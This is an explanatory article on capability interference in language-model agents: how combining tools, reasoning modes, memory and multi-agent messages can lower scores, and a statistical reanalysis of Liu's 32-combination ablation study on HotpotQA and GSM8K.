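# Capability interference: when helpful features of a language-model system make each other worse

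## Background: the features of a language-model system

Capability interference is a loss of performance or safety that occurs when a language-model system combines features that are each helpful or harmless on their own. A language model is a program that reads text and generates more text. Coding assistants and similar products add features to the model, which are parts that a developer can switch on or off. These include a web search tool, a mode in which the model works through a problem in writing before it answers, a memory of earlier sessions, and a second model that shares the work.

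Developers usually add a feature because the system scored better with it than without it. An invented example shows how that comparison can go wrong. One system answers the same 100 questions four times:

| Active features | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| Search tool only | 62 |
| Reasoning mode only | 60 |
| Both | 55 |

The bare model scores 50. The search tool alone adds 12 correct answers and the reasoning mode alone adds 10, so a developer who tests each one separately will keep both. If the gains added up, the full system would score 72. If the reasoning mode fixed only mistakes that the search tool already fixes, the score should still be 62. The full system scores only 55, and switching off either feature would raise its score. A developer who compared it only with the bare model would miss the problem, because 55 is still better than 50.

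Published scores of this kind come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Two benchmarks recur in research on interference. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems. HotpotQA is a set of factual questions that each need two documents, such as one that names a film's director and another that gives the director's birthplace. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, scored GSM8K by the share of answers that exactly match the correct one, and HotpotQA by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one.

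### One request and one context window

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent simply as a language model using tools autonomously in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a text and sends it to the model. The model replies with a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the text, and sends the whole text back. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool.

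Codex resends everything on each pass, so an earlier step can influence the model only if the text still contains some trace of it. That text has a maximum length, called the context window, which covers both what the model reads and what it writes. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

A simulated session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window* puts numbers on this for Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. The user asks for a repair to a login bug. The model asks for the file that handles logins, and the harness returns its contents. The model then opens three more files, runs a search, explains the bug, edits two files and runs the project's tests. By the end of the task the window holds the following, with some of Anthropic's items added together:

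| Contents of the window | Tokens |
|---|---|
| General instructions on behaviour and tool use | 4,200 |
| Memory: notes from earlier sessions | 680 |
| Details of the computer and the working folder | 280 |
| Names of external tools | 120 |
| One-line descriptions of ready-made procedures ("skills") | 450 |
| The user's preferences and the project's conventions | 2,120 |
| The user's request | 45 |
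| Tool results: four files, a search, a test run | 8,700 |
| Rules and formatting reports that the harness adds along the way | 890 |
| The model's own explanation, edits and summary | 2,200 |

The request accounts for 45 of roughly 19,700 tokens. The 7,850 tokens above it in the table load before the user types anything. The user also sees much less than the model receives. When the model opens the login file, one line appears on the screen, but 2,400 tokens enter the context window.

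Memory in such a system is additional text in the context window, and the model itself does not change between sessions. The model writes notes to a file, such as build commands it has worked out or mistakes to avoid. At the start of the next session, the harness copies the beginning of that file (up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes) into the window.

A message from another agent arrives in much the same way. Suppose one session is repairing the login code while a second session on the same computer changes the project's database. As Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* explains, the harness waits for a gap between two tool calls and then inserts the message as plain text, with the sender's name. In Anthropic's sample message, the sender reports that the database change has finished and names a new column. The receiving model gets only the message, without the sender's history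 or files.

Instructions, memory, the request, tool results and messages all end up in a single sequence of text, and the model generates its next words from the whole sequence. The items carry labels. In Codex, Bolin writes, each item in the initial prompt has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. From highest to lowest, the roles are "system", "developer", "user" and "assistant". These labels give the model more information but don't isolate the items from one another. A tool description can therefore affect how the model reasons, or an old note can affect which tool it picks, even though no code connects the two features.

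Each agent has its own window. In the same simulation, the user next asks for some research, and the model passes the task to a subagent, a second copy of the model with a fresh window. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result, and only that result enters the first window. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes larger teams whose members also have separate windows and exchange messages. When a conversation grows too long, the harness can replace it with a summary, which removes the exact wording of earlier files and tool results from the window.

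Current context windows are large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a million for Fable 5.1 and 200,000 for the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The login repair would fill about 2 per cent of a million-token window, so lack of room is a poor explanation for interference in a task of this size. The more interesting question is how the text affects the model once it fits.

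### Reasoning modes, tool calling, harness and social context

A reasoning mode is a setting in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For example, a GSM8K-style problem might ask how many rolls a baker has left after filling 12 boxes with 8 rolls each and selling 30 rolls. Without the mode, the model writes "66" immediately, while in reasoning mode it first writes that 12 times 8 is 96 and that 96 minus 30 is 66. These steps are called the chain of thought, and they take up space in the context window like any other text.

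Liu switched reasoning on by adding formatting instructions to the prompt, while many recent models have a built-in mode that a developer controls with a parameter. Some of the newest models don't let developers turn reasoning off. OpenAI lists five levels of reasoning effort for GPT-6 Astra, from "low" to "max", with no "off", and Anthropic describes the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1 as always on. Researchers can still compare more reasoning with less in these models, but they cannot easily test the condition in the top row of the invented table, which has neither feature.

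Tool calling is how a model gets outside software to do something. Codex gives the model a description of a tool named "shell", which runs commands on the user's computer, and specifies that a request must include the command and may include a folder and a time limit. In Bolin's example, the user wants a diagram added to a project's introductory file. The model writes a structured request that names the shell tool and the command for displaying that file. The harness, not the model, runs the command and appends the file's contents to the model's input, with an identifier that links the output to the request. The model must choose the tool, fill in the request correctly and use the result, and each of these steps can go wrong separately.

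*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the part of the system that determines what the model observes, remembers and can execute. Other researchers call it a scaffold. By default, the harness in Claude Code lists external tools by name only, and the model loads a full description when a task needs it. A user can change this setting so that every description loads at the start. The model and the tools stay the same, but the model reads different text, so a score from one arrangement may not carry over to the other. Any claim that "model X gets worse with many tools" therefore needs to specify the harness.

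Social context is any information in the text the model reads about other agents or people, including their presence, their identity, and what they have written or answered. The database message is an example. Claude Code labels it as coming from another session and not from the user, and such a message never counts as the user's consent to anything. The same sentence would have carried more authority if the user had typed it. Researchers can vary social context just as easily, for instance by writing above the baker's problem that three other agents answered 60.

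### From telephone features to language models

Telephone engineers ran into this difficulty long before language models existed. According to *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999), computer-controlled switches made optional features such as call forwarding possible in the 1960s, and developers have thought of telephone software in terms of features ever since. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2003) reviewed the research on how such features interact. Different developers typically add features at different times and test each one alone or with one particular service.

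The standard example involves only one telephone subscriber, who has both call waiting and call forwarding when busy. Call waiting alerts a person who is already on the phone to a second caller, while call forwarding when busy sends the second caller to another number. If a second call comes in during a conversation, the network can either alert the subscriber or forward the call, so one of the two features fails even though each would have passed its own tests.

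A second example from Calder and colleagues involves three people and is harder to spot. Alice has a screening feature that stops calls from her phone to Carol, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy. If Alice calls Bob while he is busy, the system must either connect her to Carol, which defeats Alice's feature, or refuse to, which defeats Bob's. This can happen even if neither of them knows that the other's feature exists. The number of cases to check also grows quickly, since ten optional features make 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations. Calder and colleagues concluded that neither manual inspection nor simple testing was workable in general.

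Zave stresses that some feature interactions are useful. In one example, several features each provide a way to handle a busy line, and they are ranked so that only the one with the highest priority acts. The designers intended the others to do nothing, even though they should act by their own descriptions.

The analogy with language models is limited. A careful reader could predict from the specifications that call waiting and call forwarding will clash, but the descriptions of a search tool and a reasoning mode don't contradict each other. If these two interfere, the effect is usually a lower average score over many questions, which takes an experiment to detect.

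In both fields, a system may combine parts that were built separately. Magentic-One is a team of agents that write code, run commands and browse the web. Microsoft built it as a single product and could adjust any part that caused trouble. In *Tool-space Interference*, Easterbrook and Payne contrast this with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets developers package tools so that any user can plug them into an agent. The people who wrote the tools may never have seen the agent or one another's tools.

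Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) introduced the first of the names now in use. Tool-space interference occurs when otherwise reasonable tools or agents make a system less effective by being present together. Microsoft Research's example is Magentic-One with an added set of tools for GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Magentic-One can then reach the same project through the website, the command line or the new tools, and has to choose among them at every step. The browser and the command line can also end up on different versions of the code, because switching versions in one does not switch them in the other. Microsoft Research counts longer sequences of actions and higher costs as interference, even when the task succeeds.

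*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "capability interference" for a conflict that arises in training when a single set of model parameters has to serve both reasoning and tool use. The term fits the wider phenomenon equally well, whether the conflict arises while developers train a model or while people use it. In May 2026 Liu added the term "cross-component interference" for any case where adding a component lowers the score of the components already present. This definition covers any cause, and the added component need not have been useful on its own.

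## What counts as interference

Liu uses the word "interference" more broadly than other researchers do. A writer can easily prove the broad claim and then discuss the result as if it proved the narrow one.

"Interference" can refer to three different claims. Each compares one system's scores on the same questions with different features active. For two features A and B, there are four scores: f(0) with neither feature, f(A) and f(B) with only that feature, and f(AB) with both. More generally, f(C) is the score with a set of features C active.

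### Three claims

A negative marginal effect means that adding a feature s to a system that already has the features C lowers its score:

f(C with s) − f(C) < 0

This is what Liu calls cross-component interference. Checking it takes only two measurements, one before the change and one after.

A negative interaction contrast means that two features together gain less than the sum of their separate gains:

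f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(0) < 0

The formula is easier to read when grouped as [f(AB) − f(A)] − [f(B) − f(0)], which is the effect of adding B when A is already present minus the effect of adding B to the bare system. In the invented example, the system scored 50 on its own, 62 with the search tool, 60 with the reasoning mode and 55 with both. Adding the reasoning mode raises the score by 10 points without the search tool and lowers it by 7 with it, so the contrast is −17. Medical researchers use the same formula for trials in which patients receive one treatment, the other, both or neither (Walter and Belo, 2023, *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*).

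Joint loss means that each feature helps alone, yet the pair scores below the better of the two:

f(A) > f(0), f(B) > f(0), and f(AB) < max(f(A), f(B))

The invented example is a case of joint loss, since 55 is below 62. Joint loss always includes a negative marginal effect, because adding the weaker feature to the stronger one lowers the score. But a negative marginal effect doesn't always mean joint loss. Suppose a system has a memory full of outdated notes that reduce its number of correct answers by 5, with or without the search tool. The scores are then 50 with neither, 62 with search, 45 with the notes and 57 with both. The notes have a negative marginal effect in both cases, but the contrast is zero, so they don't interact with search. Testing the notes on the bare model would have revealed the problem.

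Joint loss also comes in two forms, which call for different repairs. In the invented example, switching off either feature raises the score. If the scores were instead 50 with neither feature, 70 with A alone, 60 with B alone and 65 with both, switching off B would raise the score to 70, but switching off A would lower it to 60.

### Why joint loss holds on every scale

A researcher can express the same results as percentages of correct answers, error rates or some other unit, and the contrast may change with the unit. But if two features show joint loss, their contrast is negative on every increasing scale, meaning every scale on which better results get higher numbers.

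To prove this, let g be the function that converts the original scores to the new scale, and let A be the better of the two features (or either one, if they tie).

- Joint loss means that f(AB) < f(A). Since g keeps the order, g(f(AB)) − g(f(A)) is negative.
- B helps alone, so f(B) > f(0), and g(f(B)) − g(f(0)) is positive.
- The contrast on the new scale is [g(f(AB)) − g(f(A))] − [g(f(B)) − g(f(0))]. This is a negative number minus a positive one, so it is negative.

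The argument requires only that the pair does worse than A and that B does better than nothing. The sizes of these differences don't matter. Crona, Gavryushkin and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring genetic interactions from comparative fitness data*, reached the same result for pairs of mutations, where biologists often know which of two organisms is fitter but not by how much. Four different scores can fall in 24 possible orders. Eight of these make the contrast negative, eight make it positive, and in the other eight the sign depends on the sizes of the differences.

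The proof still works if B does no harm alone, even if it doesn't help. For example, adding a memory might leave the bare model's score unchanged but lower the score of a system with a search tool by 5 points. This isn't joint loss as defined above, because the memory doesn't help alone, but the contrast is still negative on every increasing scale.

Crona (2020), in *Rank orders and signed interactions in evolutionary biology*, showed that for two factors, the order of the scores determines the sign of the contrast exactly when the effect of at least one factor changes direction depending on the other. If both features help alone, a harmful interaction of this kind is the same as joint loss. So whenever the pair beats each single feature, some increasing rescaling of the scores makes the contrast zero or positive.

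### Redundancy and the choice of scale

The second scale in the following table is log-odds. The odds are the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A score of 50 per cent has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. At 90 per cent the odds are 9 and the log-odds about 2.20, and at 99 per cent they are 99 and about 4.60. Log-odds have no upper limit, and the same gain in percentage points adds more log-odds near 100 per cent than near 50. A gain of 9 points adds 0.36 when it starts from 50 per cent and 2.40 when it starts from 90 per cent.

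| Neither | A | B | Both | Contrast in points | Contrast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 65% | 60% | −25 | −1.06 |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 95% | −35 | −1.45 |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 99% | −31 | +0.20 |

The system that scores 60 per cent with both features shows joint loss, and both contrasts are negative, as they must be.

The system that scores 95 per cent has a larger negative contrast on both scales, but it still scores higher than it would with either or both features switched off. The contrast comes from redundancy. Out of 100 questions, the bare model gets 50 wrong. Each feature alone corrects 40 of these mistakes, and together they correct 45. If neither feature spoils a right answer, both must correct the same 35 mistakes, which is the size of the contrast. *The geometry of partial fitness orders* describes the same pattern in genetics as diminishing returns: several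 useful mutations help together, but by less than the sum of their separate effects. Redundancy can still be a reason to drop a feature, since the last 5 points may take as much time and money as the first 40. It can also mislead a developer who removes features one at a time. Removing either feature lowers the score by only 5 points, which makes both look dispensable, but removing both lowers it by 45.

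The system that scores 99 per cent is hard to classify because its contrast is negative in points but positive in log-odds. If the separate gains of 40 points added up, the pair would score 130 per cent, which is impossible. Even a perfect score would give a contrast of −30, so the contrast in points had to be negative. In log-odds, the two gains add up to a score of about 98.8 per cent. A result of 95 falls short of that, and a result of 99 narrowly exceeds it. With one more mistake on a test of 100 questions, the pair would score 98 and its contrast in log-odds would be −0.50.

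Moving to log-odds doesn't remove the difficulty, either. A user might reasonably care about the average number of questions per mistake. On this scale, the system that reached 95 per cent has scores of 2, 10, 10 and 20, and its contrast is +2. Crona's result guarantees that such a scale exists.

Whether two factors appear to interact depends on the scale used to measure the outcome, and no scale is neutral. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that if two factors both influence an outcome, the effect of one will depend on the other when effects are measured as differences, as ratios, or both. For example, a gene variant that makes people 1 per cent taller adds more centimetres to men than to women, because men are taller on average, so it appears to interact with sex when height is measured in centimetres. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based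 G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) examined 188 statistically significant interactions between sex and genetic scores, which sum up the effects of many variants. Taking logarithms of the measured traits made 23 per cent of the interactions non-significant, and using the best scale from a wider family made 46 per cent non-significant. Many interactions involving testosterone remained significant on every scale they tried, which fits the hormone's different biology in men and women.

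Costantino and colleagues conclude that the right scale depends on the purpose. The *Annual Research Review* on developmental disorders similarly reports that, for yes-or-no outcomes, differences in rates are the accepted choice for public health, while ratios can suit a question about mechanism better. This distinction applies quite well to language models. A company that pays for each wrong answer should count answers, in points. A researcher who wants to know whether two features work by separate means has good reason to prefer log-odds, the scale that Li and colleagues use for their interaction coefficients. But anyone who claims interference from a contrast alone, without joint loss, needs to name the scale and justify it.

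### Length and trade-offs between measures

Even a clear case of joint loss can be caused by input length alone. A new feature adds text to the context window, such as tool descriptions or old notes, and a model may do worse with a longer input whatever that input contains. Running feature A with neutral filler of the same length as the text B would add tests for this. Suppose A alone scores 70, A with B scores 60, and A with the filler scores 61. Then almost all of the loss comes from length. If A with the filler scores 69, most of the loss comes from B's content. Both cases count as joint loss if B helps alone, but shortening B's text might fix the problem when length is the cause and would do little when content is.

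The definitions also assume a single measure f, but features often improve one measure while damaging another. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) reports examples from audio-language models, which take recorded sound as well as text. The models had to find the right part of a recording, recover the question in it and answer that question, with the final answer inside prescribed tags. An instruction to work through these steps in order raised Kimi-Audio's accuracy on mathematical questions by 6.1 points but lowered the share of its answers in the prescribed format by 15.2 points. Whether the instruction helped Kimi-Audio therefore depends on whether a correct answer outside the tags counts.

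For another model, MiniCPM-o, mathematical accuracy rose by 41.7 points when the researchers read only the tagged answers, but hardly changed when they had a language model extract the answers. The instruction had mostly made MiniCPM-o use the tags, raising its format compliance by 68.5 points. An experiment that combines such an instruction with a second feature could show a large interaction, positive or negative, that has nothing to do with mathematics.

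Microsoft Research includes cost in its notion of interference. The same caution applies to cost, because a claim about it needs its own set of scores.

### Tasks that combine two skills

A system can also fail because a question requires two skills at once, even if the system's features haven't changed. Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCoMa*, measured this with questions that require a choice based on everyday knowledge and then one arithmetic operation. In one question, a garage contains a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and the model has to work out how many items must go into a weatherproof cabinet meant for all the electrical ones. The answer is five. The researchers also tested each step separately. For the first, they asked which items go into the cabinet. For the second, they named the drill, the cords and the leaf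 blower and asked only for the number of items.

Alazraki and colleagues tested 61 models with openly available weights, all from 2025 or earlier. Median accuracy was above 85 per cent on each half of a question, and the models typically solved both halves in nearly 75 per cent of cases. On the full questions, the median was 42 per cent. The 16 models they examined more closely averaged 80 per cent for both halves and 51 per cent for the full question. The loss of "nearly 30%" in their summary is this difference of 29 percentage points, so these models failed on more than a third of what they seemed able to do. People with no special training showed no such drop. They answered 83 per cent of the full questions correctly and both halves in 79 per cent of cases, although different people answered the different parts.

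Length explains little of the gap. The arithmetic half was already about as long as the full question, and the researchers made the other half as long by adding the numbers, which are irrelevant to the choice of items. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the better models, fell from 94 to 92 per cent on the lengthened version, but it scored only 73 per cent on the full questions. The added numbers lowered the scores of smaller models more. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81 to 63 per cent, but it scored only 33 per cent on the full questions.

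The mixture of skills seems to matter more than the number of steps. On Bamboogle, a benchmark whose questions join two facts, the same 16 models solved both halves in 53 per cent of cases and the full question in 52. On MultiArith, which joins two arithmetic steps, the average gap was below one point. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that questions mixing everyday knowledge with arithmetic are rare in training data, and that models treat them as pure arithmetic. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal units most involved in the full questions overlapped by 39 per cent with those for the arithmetic half and by only 3 per cent with those for the everyday-knowledge half. This fits the explanation, but the comparison covered only two small models and doesn't show that the low overlap causes the errors.

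They also ran a few commercial models. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 88 per cent of each half and 72 per cent of the full questions, on a set of only 60 questions. It must therefore have solved both halves in between 76 and 88 per cent of cases, so its gap was between 4 and 16 points. The older GPT-4o scored 72 and 76 per cent on the halves and 68 per cent on the full questions, which is compatible with no gap. None of the leading models of late 2026 was tested, and the open models' 29-point gap is a poor guide to how those models would perform.

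*Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) reports a comparable drop on web pages assembled from familiar parts. As the number of parts rose from three to eight, the success rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 85 to 19 per cent and that of GPT-4o-mini from 97 to 46. Some decline is expected, since each additional part is another chance to fail, but both models did far worse than this would explain. If every part had the same independent chance of failure, the rates at three parts would imply about 65 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 92 per cent for GPT-4o-mini at eight.

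These are serious weaknesses, but they aren't interference between features. The four scores in the definitions come from different systems answering the same questions. The AgentCoMa experiment compares one system's scores on different questions, with no feature to switch off and therefore no f(0).

A developer could confuse interference between tools with a model's weakness on a certain kind of question. Suppose a shopping assistant has a product search and a calculator. The search passes a test on product questions and the calculator passes a test on sums, but the assistant does badly on questions that need both. The tools may be interfering with each other, or the model may be poor at these mixed questions whatever tools it has. The developer could separate the two explanations by running the assistant on the same mixed questions with neither tool, each tool alone, and both.

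### The loose definition and the strict one

The loose definition counts every negative marginal effect as interference, which is practical for a developer deciding whether to add a feature to a working system. If the feature lowers the system's score, it should stay out, whether it is harmful in every system or only in combination with this system's other features. The loose definition also requires few runs to apply. For a system with ten features, a developer can measure the full system and then the ten versions with one feature missing. These 11 runs are enough to identify every feature whose removal would raise the full system's score, whereas testing all possible combinations would take 1,024 runs.

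The strict definition requires joint loss, which limits it to failures that separate tests cannot reveal. Suppose two products have a bare model that scores 50, and in both, feature A alone raises the score to 70 and feature B alone raises it to 65. With both features on, one product scores 80 and the other scores 60. The separate tests give the same results for both products, so only a test of the two features together can tell them apart. The outdated notes, by contrast, also lower the score when added to the bare model. Calling both cases interference hides the fact that separate tests catch one problem and miss the other.

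A negative contrast would be a poor substitute for either definition. It would include the pair that reaches 95 per cent, although that pair is the best system available, and would exclude the outdated notes, which a developer should remove. The contrast should be used to measure the size of an interaction after the four scores have shown what kind it is.

The strict definition requires both features to help when used alone, so it excludes a feature that has no effect alone but does harm when combined with another. Testing each feature separately would miss this harm too. The sensible fix is to require only that neither feature does harm alone, and the proof above also covers that case.

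Much of the practical dispute is about how often joint loss occurs. Developers can keep testing features one at a time and discarding the bad ones if most harmful additions are harmful by themselves. But if joint loss is common, a feature's success in its own test is weak evidence that it belongs in the finished system. Showing that a full system performs worse than a smaller version of itself is enough to support the loose claim, but distinguishing between these two possibilities also requires scores for the bare model and for each feature alone.

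## Five agent components tested in every combination

Liu, a data scientist at Amazon, tested all 32 combinations of five common agent components, from the bare model to the full set. The paper concludes that in every setting some smaller set did at least as well as all five. The data show a loss in one small model, but they are much weaker evidence that components which help on their own make each other worse.

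### The five components

Each component is a short block of text in the model's instructions. For HotpotQA, the blocks are:

- Tools: three commands, named Search, Lookup and Finish, with directions for using them.
- Planning: before each action, work out what information is missing and how best to find it.
- Memory: keep track of confirmed facts, earlier searches and missing information.
- Structured reasoning: at each step, write down the evidence, the gaps, a chain of reasoning and the next step.
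- Reflection: after each result, ask whether it was useful and whether it is time to answer.

The blocks are 258 to 447 characters long. "Memory" here is only an instruction to keep notes, and nothing carries over between sessions.

The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in July 2024 and which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It ran with all 32 combinations of components on 100 questions from each benchmark, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did the same on HotpotQA only. Two small Qwen2.5 models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with only some of the combinations. Each model could take at most four steps per question and write at most 256 tokens per step. The step limit is tight for HotpotQA, where a typical question takes two searches and a third step to submit the answer.

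Most of the scores come from a single run. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, where Liu repeated 16 of the combinations with ten random seeds. A seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, so each new seed gives a fresh run.

### Tools alone against all five

| Model and benchmark | Runs | Tools only | Best combination | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 10 | 0.233 | 0.233 (tools only) | 0.177 |
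| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1 | 0.22 | 0.43 (tools, reasoning, reflection) | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, HotpotQA | 1 | 0.369 | 0.441 (tools, reflection) | 0.372 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 1 | 0.396 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

On HotpotQA, adding the other four components to the tools lowered the small Llama's score from 0.233 to 0.177, a drop of 24 per cent. Liu reports this as a 32 per cent advantage for tools alone, because he divides the same difference by the lower score. Tools alone scored higher in eight of the ten runs. The p-value is 0.023, meaning that if the two systems were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 2 per cent of experiments. But tools alone was singled out because it came first in the original run, so a fair test should leave that run out. Doing so raises the p-value to 0.046, which is only moderate evidence.

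The paper's count of significant results is also confusing. The text reports six comparisons against tools alone, five of them significant, but the table lists ten, six of them with p-values below 0.05. More comparisons produce more chance findings, so Holm's correction requires smaller p-values as the number of comparisons grows. Liu applied it to six comparisons, and four stayed significant. If it is applied to all ten in the table, only two stay significant, and neither is the full system. They are tools with planning and structured reasoning, and the same set with reflection added.

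The claim that some smaller set matches or beats the full set everywhere is weaker than it sounds, because scores vary by chance and the full set is compared with many others. If all 16 combinations with tools were equally good, at least one of the other 15 would beat the full set in 15 experiments out of 16. This is a serious problem for the 70B result, where the full set did slightly better than tools alone and the gap to the best combination has a p-value of 0.13. The GSM8K gap is larger, with a p-value of 0.010, but that value is not adjusted for choosing the best combination after seeing the scores.

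On GSM8K, almost all of the loss comes from planning. The best three components together scored 0.43. Adding memory lowered the score only slightly, to 0.42, but adding planning as well lowered it to 0.24.

Liu also warns developers against adding components one at a time. Liu writes that every single addition to tools lowers the GSM8K score, so a developer who starts with tools would stop at 0.22 and never find the best combination. The paper's table contradicts this, because tools with reflection scored 0.33. Adding structured reasoning to those two raises the score to 0.43.

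### Shapley values

To give each component a single number, Liu used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) had already applied it to the planning, reasoning and action modules of agents. Suppose the components join the system one after another, and each gets credit for the change in score when it joins. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, of which five components have 120. For component i out of n, the formula is

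φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other components, and |S| is the number of components in S. With five components, the effect of adding the component to the bare model has a weight of one fifth, and so does the effect of adding it to the other four together. The 14 cases in between share the remaining three fifths.

In the invented example from the beginning, the search tool adds 12 points if it joins first and takes away 5 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 3.5. The reasoning mode adds 10 or takes away 7, so its value is 1.5. Both values are positive, although switching off either feature would improve the full system. A positive Shapley value therefore doesn't justify keeping a component. Nor does a negative value prove interaction, since the outdated notes in the earlier example would also have a negative value.

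On HotpotQA, tools have a Shapley value of +0.177. Liu puts this at 70 per cent of the total value, but that total counts negative values as if they were positive. The full system's gain over the bare model in that run was 0.163, which is less than the value of tools alone because the other four components together contributed −0.014. Planning has the lowest value, −0.029 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.055 to −0.003).

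Shapley values always add up to the full system's score minus the bare model's. On GSM8K the five values add up to 0.24, which is the full system's score, so the bare model must have scored 0.

### A tool block that also submits the answer

A score of 0 is a poor measure of the model's arithmetic. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), states that Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.5 per cent on GSM8K. Meta showed the model eight worked examples and let it write out its reasoning, with no agent components. The best of Liu's combinations scored about half that.

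The likely explanation is the tool block's third command, Finish. *ReAct* (2022), a design for agents that alternate between reasoning and searching, has the same three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, find a phrase on it, and finish the task with an answer. Liu's Finish command also submits the answer, so removing the tool block removes both the search tool and the prescribed way to answer. The paper acknowledges that this partly explains the very low scores without tools.

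The problem affects the 16 combinations without tools, which make up half of the experiment. They scored between 0.000 and 0.099 on HotpotQA, and these scores are meant to show whether memory, reflection and the other components help on their own. A component that made the model state its answer more plainly would look useful here, even if it did not improve the search.

The model was also a poor choice for a system with many instructions. Meta's developer guide, *Llama 3.1*, warns that the 8B version cannot reliably hold a conversation when its instructions include tool definitions, and recommends the 70B version or larger for that. The warning is about ordinary conversation and Meta's own tool formats, but it suggests that this model has trouble with several kinds of instruction at once.

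### Harmful components or harmful combinations

The full set of scores allows a direct check for joint loss. The table below shows how each component affects Llama-3.1-8B's HotpotQA score.

| Component | Added to bare model, 1 run | Added to tools, 1 run | Added to tools, 10 runs | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.237 | – | – | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.052 | −0.067 | −0.018 | +0.028 |
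| Memory | +0.028 | −0.104 | −0.006 | −0.016 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | −0.072 | −0.040 | +0.004 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.080 | −0.011 | −0.029 |

In the single run, every component except planning improved the bare model. These four components form six pairs, and each pair scored below the better of its two members, so all six strictly meet the definition of joint loss.

Most of the apparent interference disappears in the repeated runs. Tools alone scored 0.284 in the first run, well above the ten-run average of 0.233, so anything added to tools looked worse than it was. Over ten runs, the losses from adding memory, planning or structured reasoning to tools are small, with p-values between 0.36 and 0.68. Only reflection still clearly lowers the score, with a p-value of 0.008, but this result is not significant after correction for ten comparisons. The three pairs without tools have no repeated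 runs in the table, and all their scores come from systems that lacked the Finish command.

The combination of tools and reflection is thus the study's best candidate for interference. It meets the strict definition only because reflection raised the bare model's score by 0.003, which is far too little to count as help. It better fits the wider definition, in which a component that is harmless alone does harm in combination. The result doesn't carry over to the 70B model, where tools with reflection tied for the highest score. Memory was the only component besides tools that helped the 70B model alone, and the two together scored 0.412, above the 0.369 for tools alone. No pair in the 70B table shows a joint loss.

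Planning seems to hurt the small model regardless of which other components are present. In the first run, adding it lowered the HotpotQA score in 15 of 16 combinations, including the bare model. Because the bare model also got worse, testing planning alone would have raised suspicion.

Liu's regression appears to support this reading for the other components too. It predicts each score by adding a fixed effect for each component, with no interactions, and it explains 91.6 per cent of the variance among the 32 scores. A model with an extra term for each pair of components fits slightly better but predicts worse. When Liu left out each combination in turn and predicted its score from the other 31, the simple model explained 87 per cent of the variance and the pairwise model 75 per cent. Liu concludes that developers can judge each component independently, which is hard to reconcile with the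 paper's advice to test combinations.

But the 91.6 per cent mostly reflects the gap between having tools and not having them. A regression on the presence of tools alone explains 86 per cent. Among the 16 combinations with tools, which are the ones a developer would consider, the fixed effects of the other four components explain just 37 per cent. The rest could be interaction or noise. Noise is very plausible because a single combination varied by 0.027 to 0.049 from run to run, which is similar to the standard deviation of 0.040 across the 16 scores.

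A single run can be unreliable. Tools with planning, structured reasoning and reflection scored 0.254 in the first run, the third-best result of all 32 combinations, but averaged 0.170 over ten runs, the lowest of the 11 combinations in the table. The paper's main example of a component that changes from harmful to helpful depends on that first-run score. Structured reasoning lowered the score of tools alone by 0.067, but raised the score of tools with planning and reflection by 0.094, from 0.160 to 0.254.

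### The three-way term

Two components may also interact differently when a third is present. The three-way term measures this as the interaction contrast of two components with the third present, minus the same contrast without it. Liu highlights the term for tools (T), structured reasoning (S) and reflection (R):

[f(TSR) − f(TS) − f(TR) + f(T)] − [f(SR) − f(S) − f(R) + f(0)]

The paper's appendix lists the small Llama's scores, given here in the order of the formula. With tools, they are 0.271, 0.217, 0.212 and 0.284, for a contrast of +0.126. Without tools, they are 0.054, 0.099, 0.050 and 0.047, for a contrast of −0.048. The three-way term is the difference between the two contrasts, 0.174. The paper gives 0.175, presumably calculated from unrounded scores.

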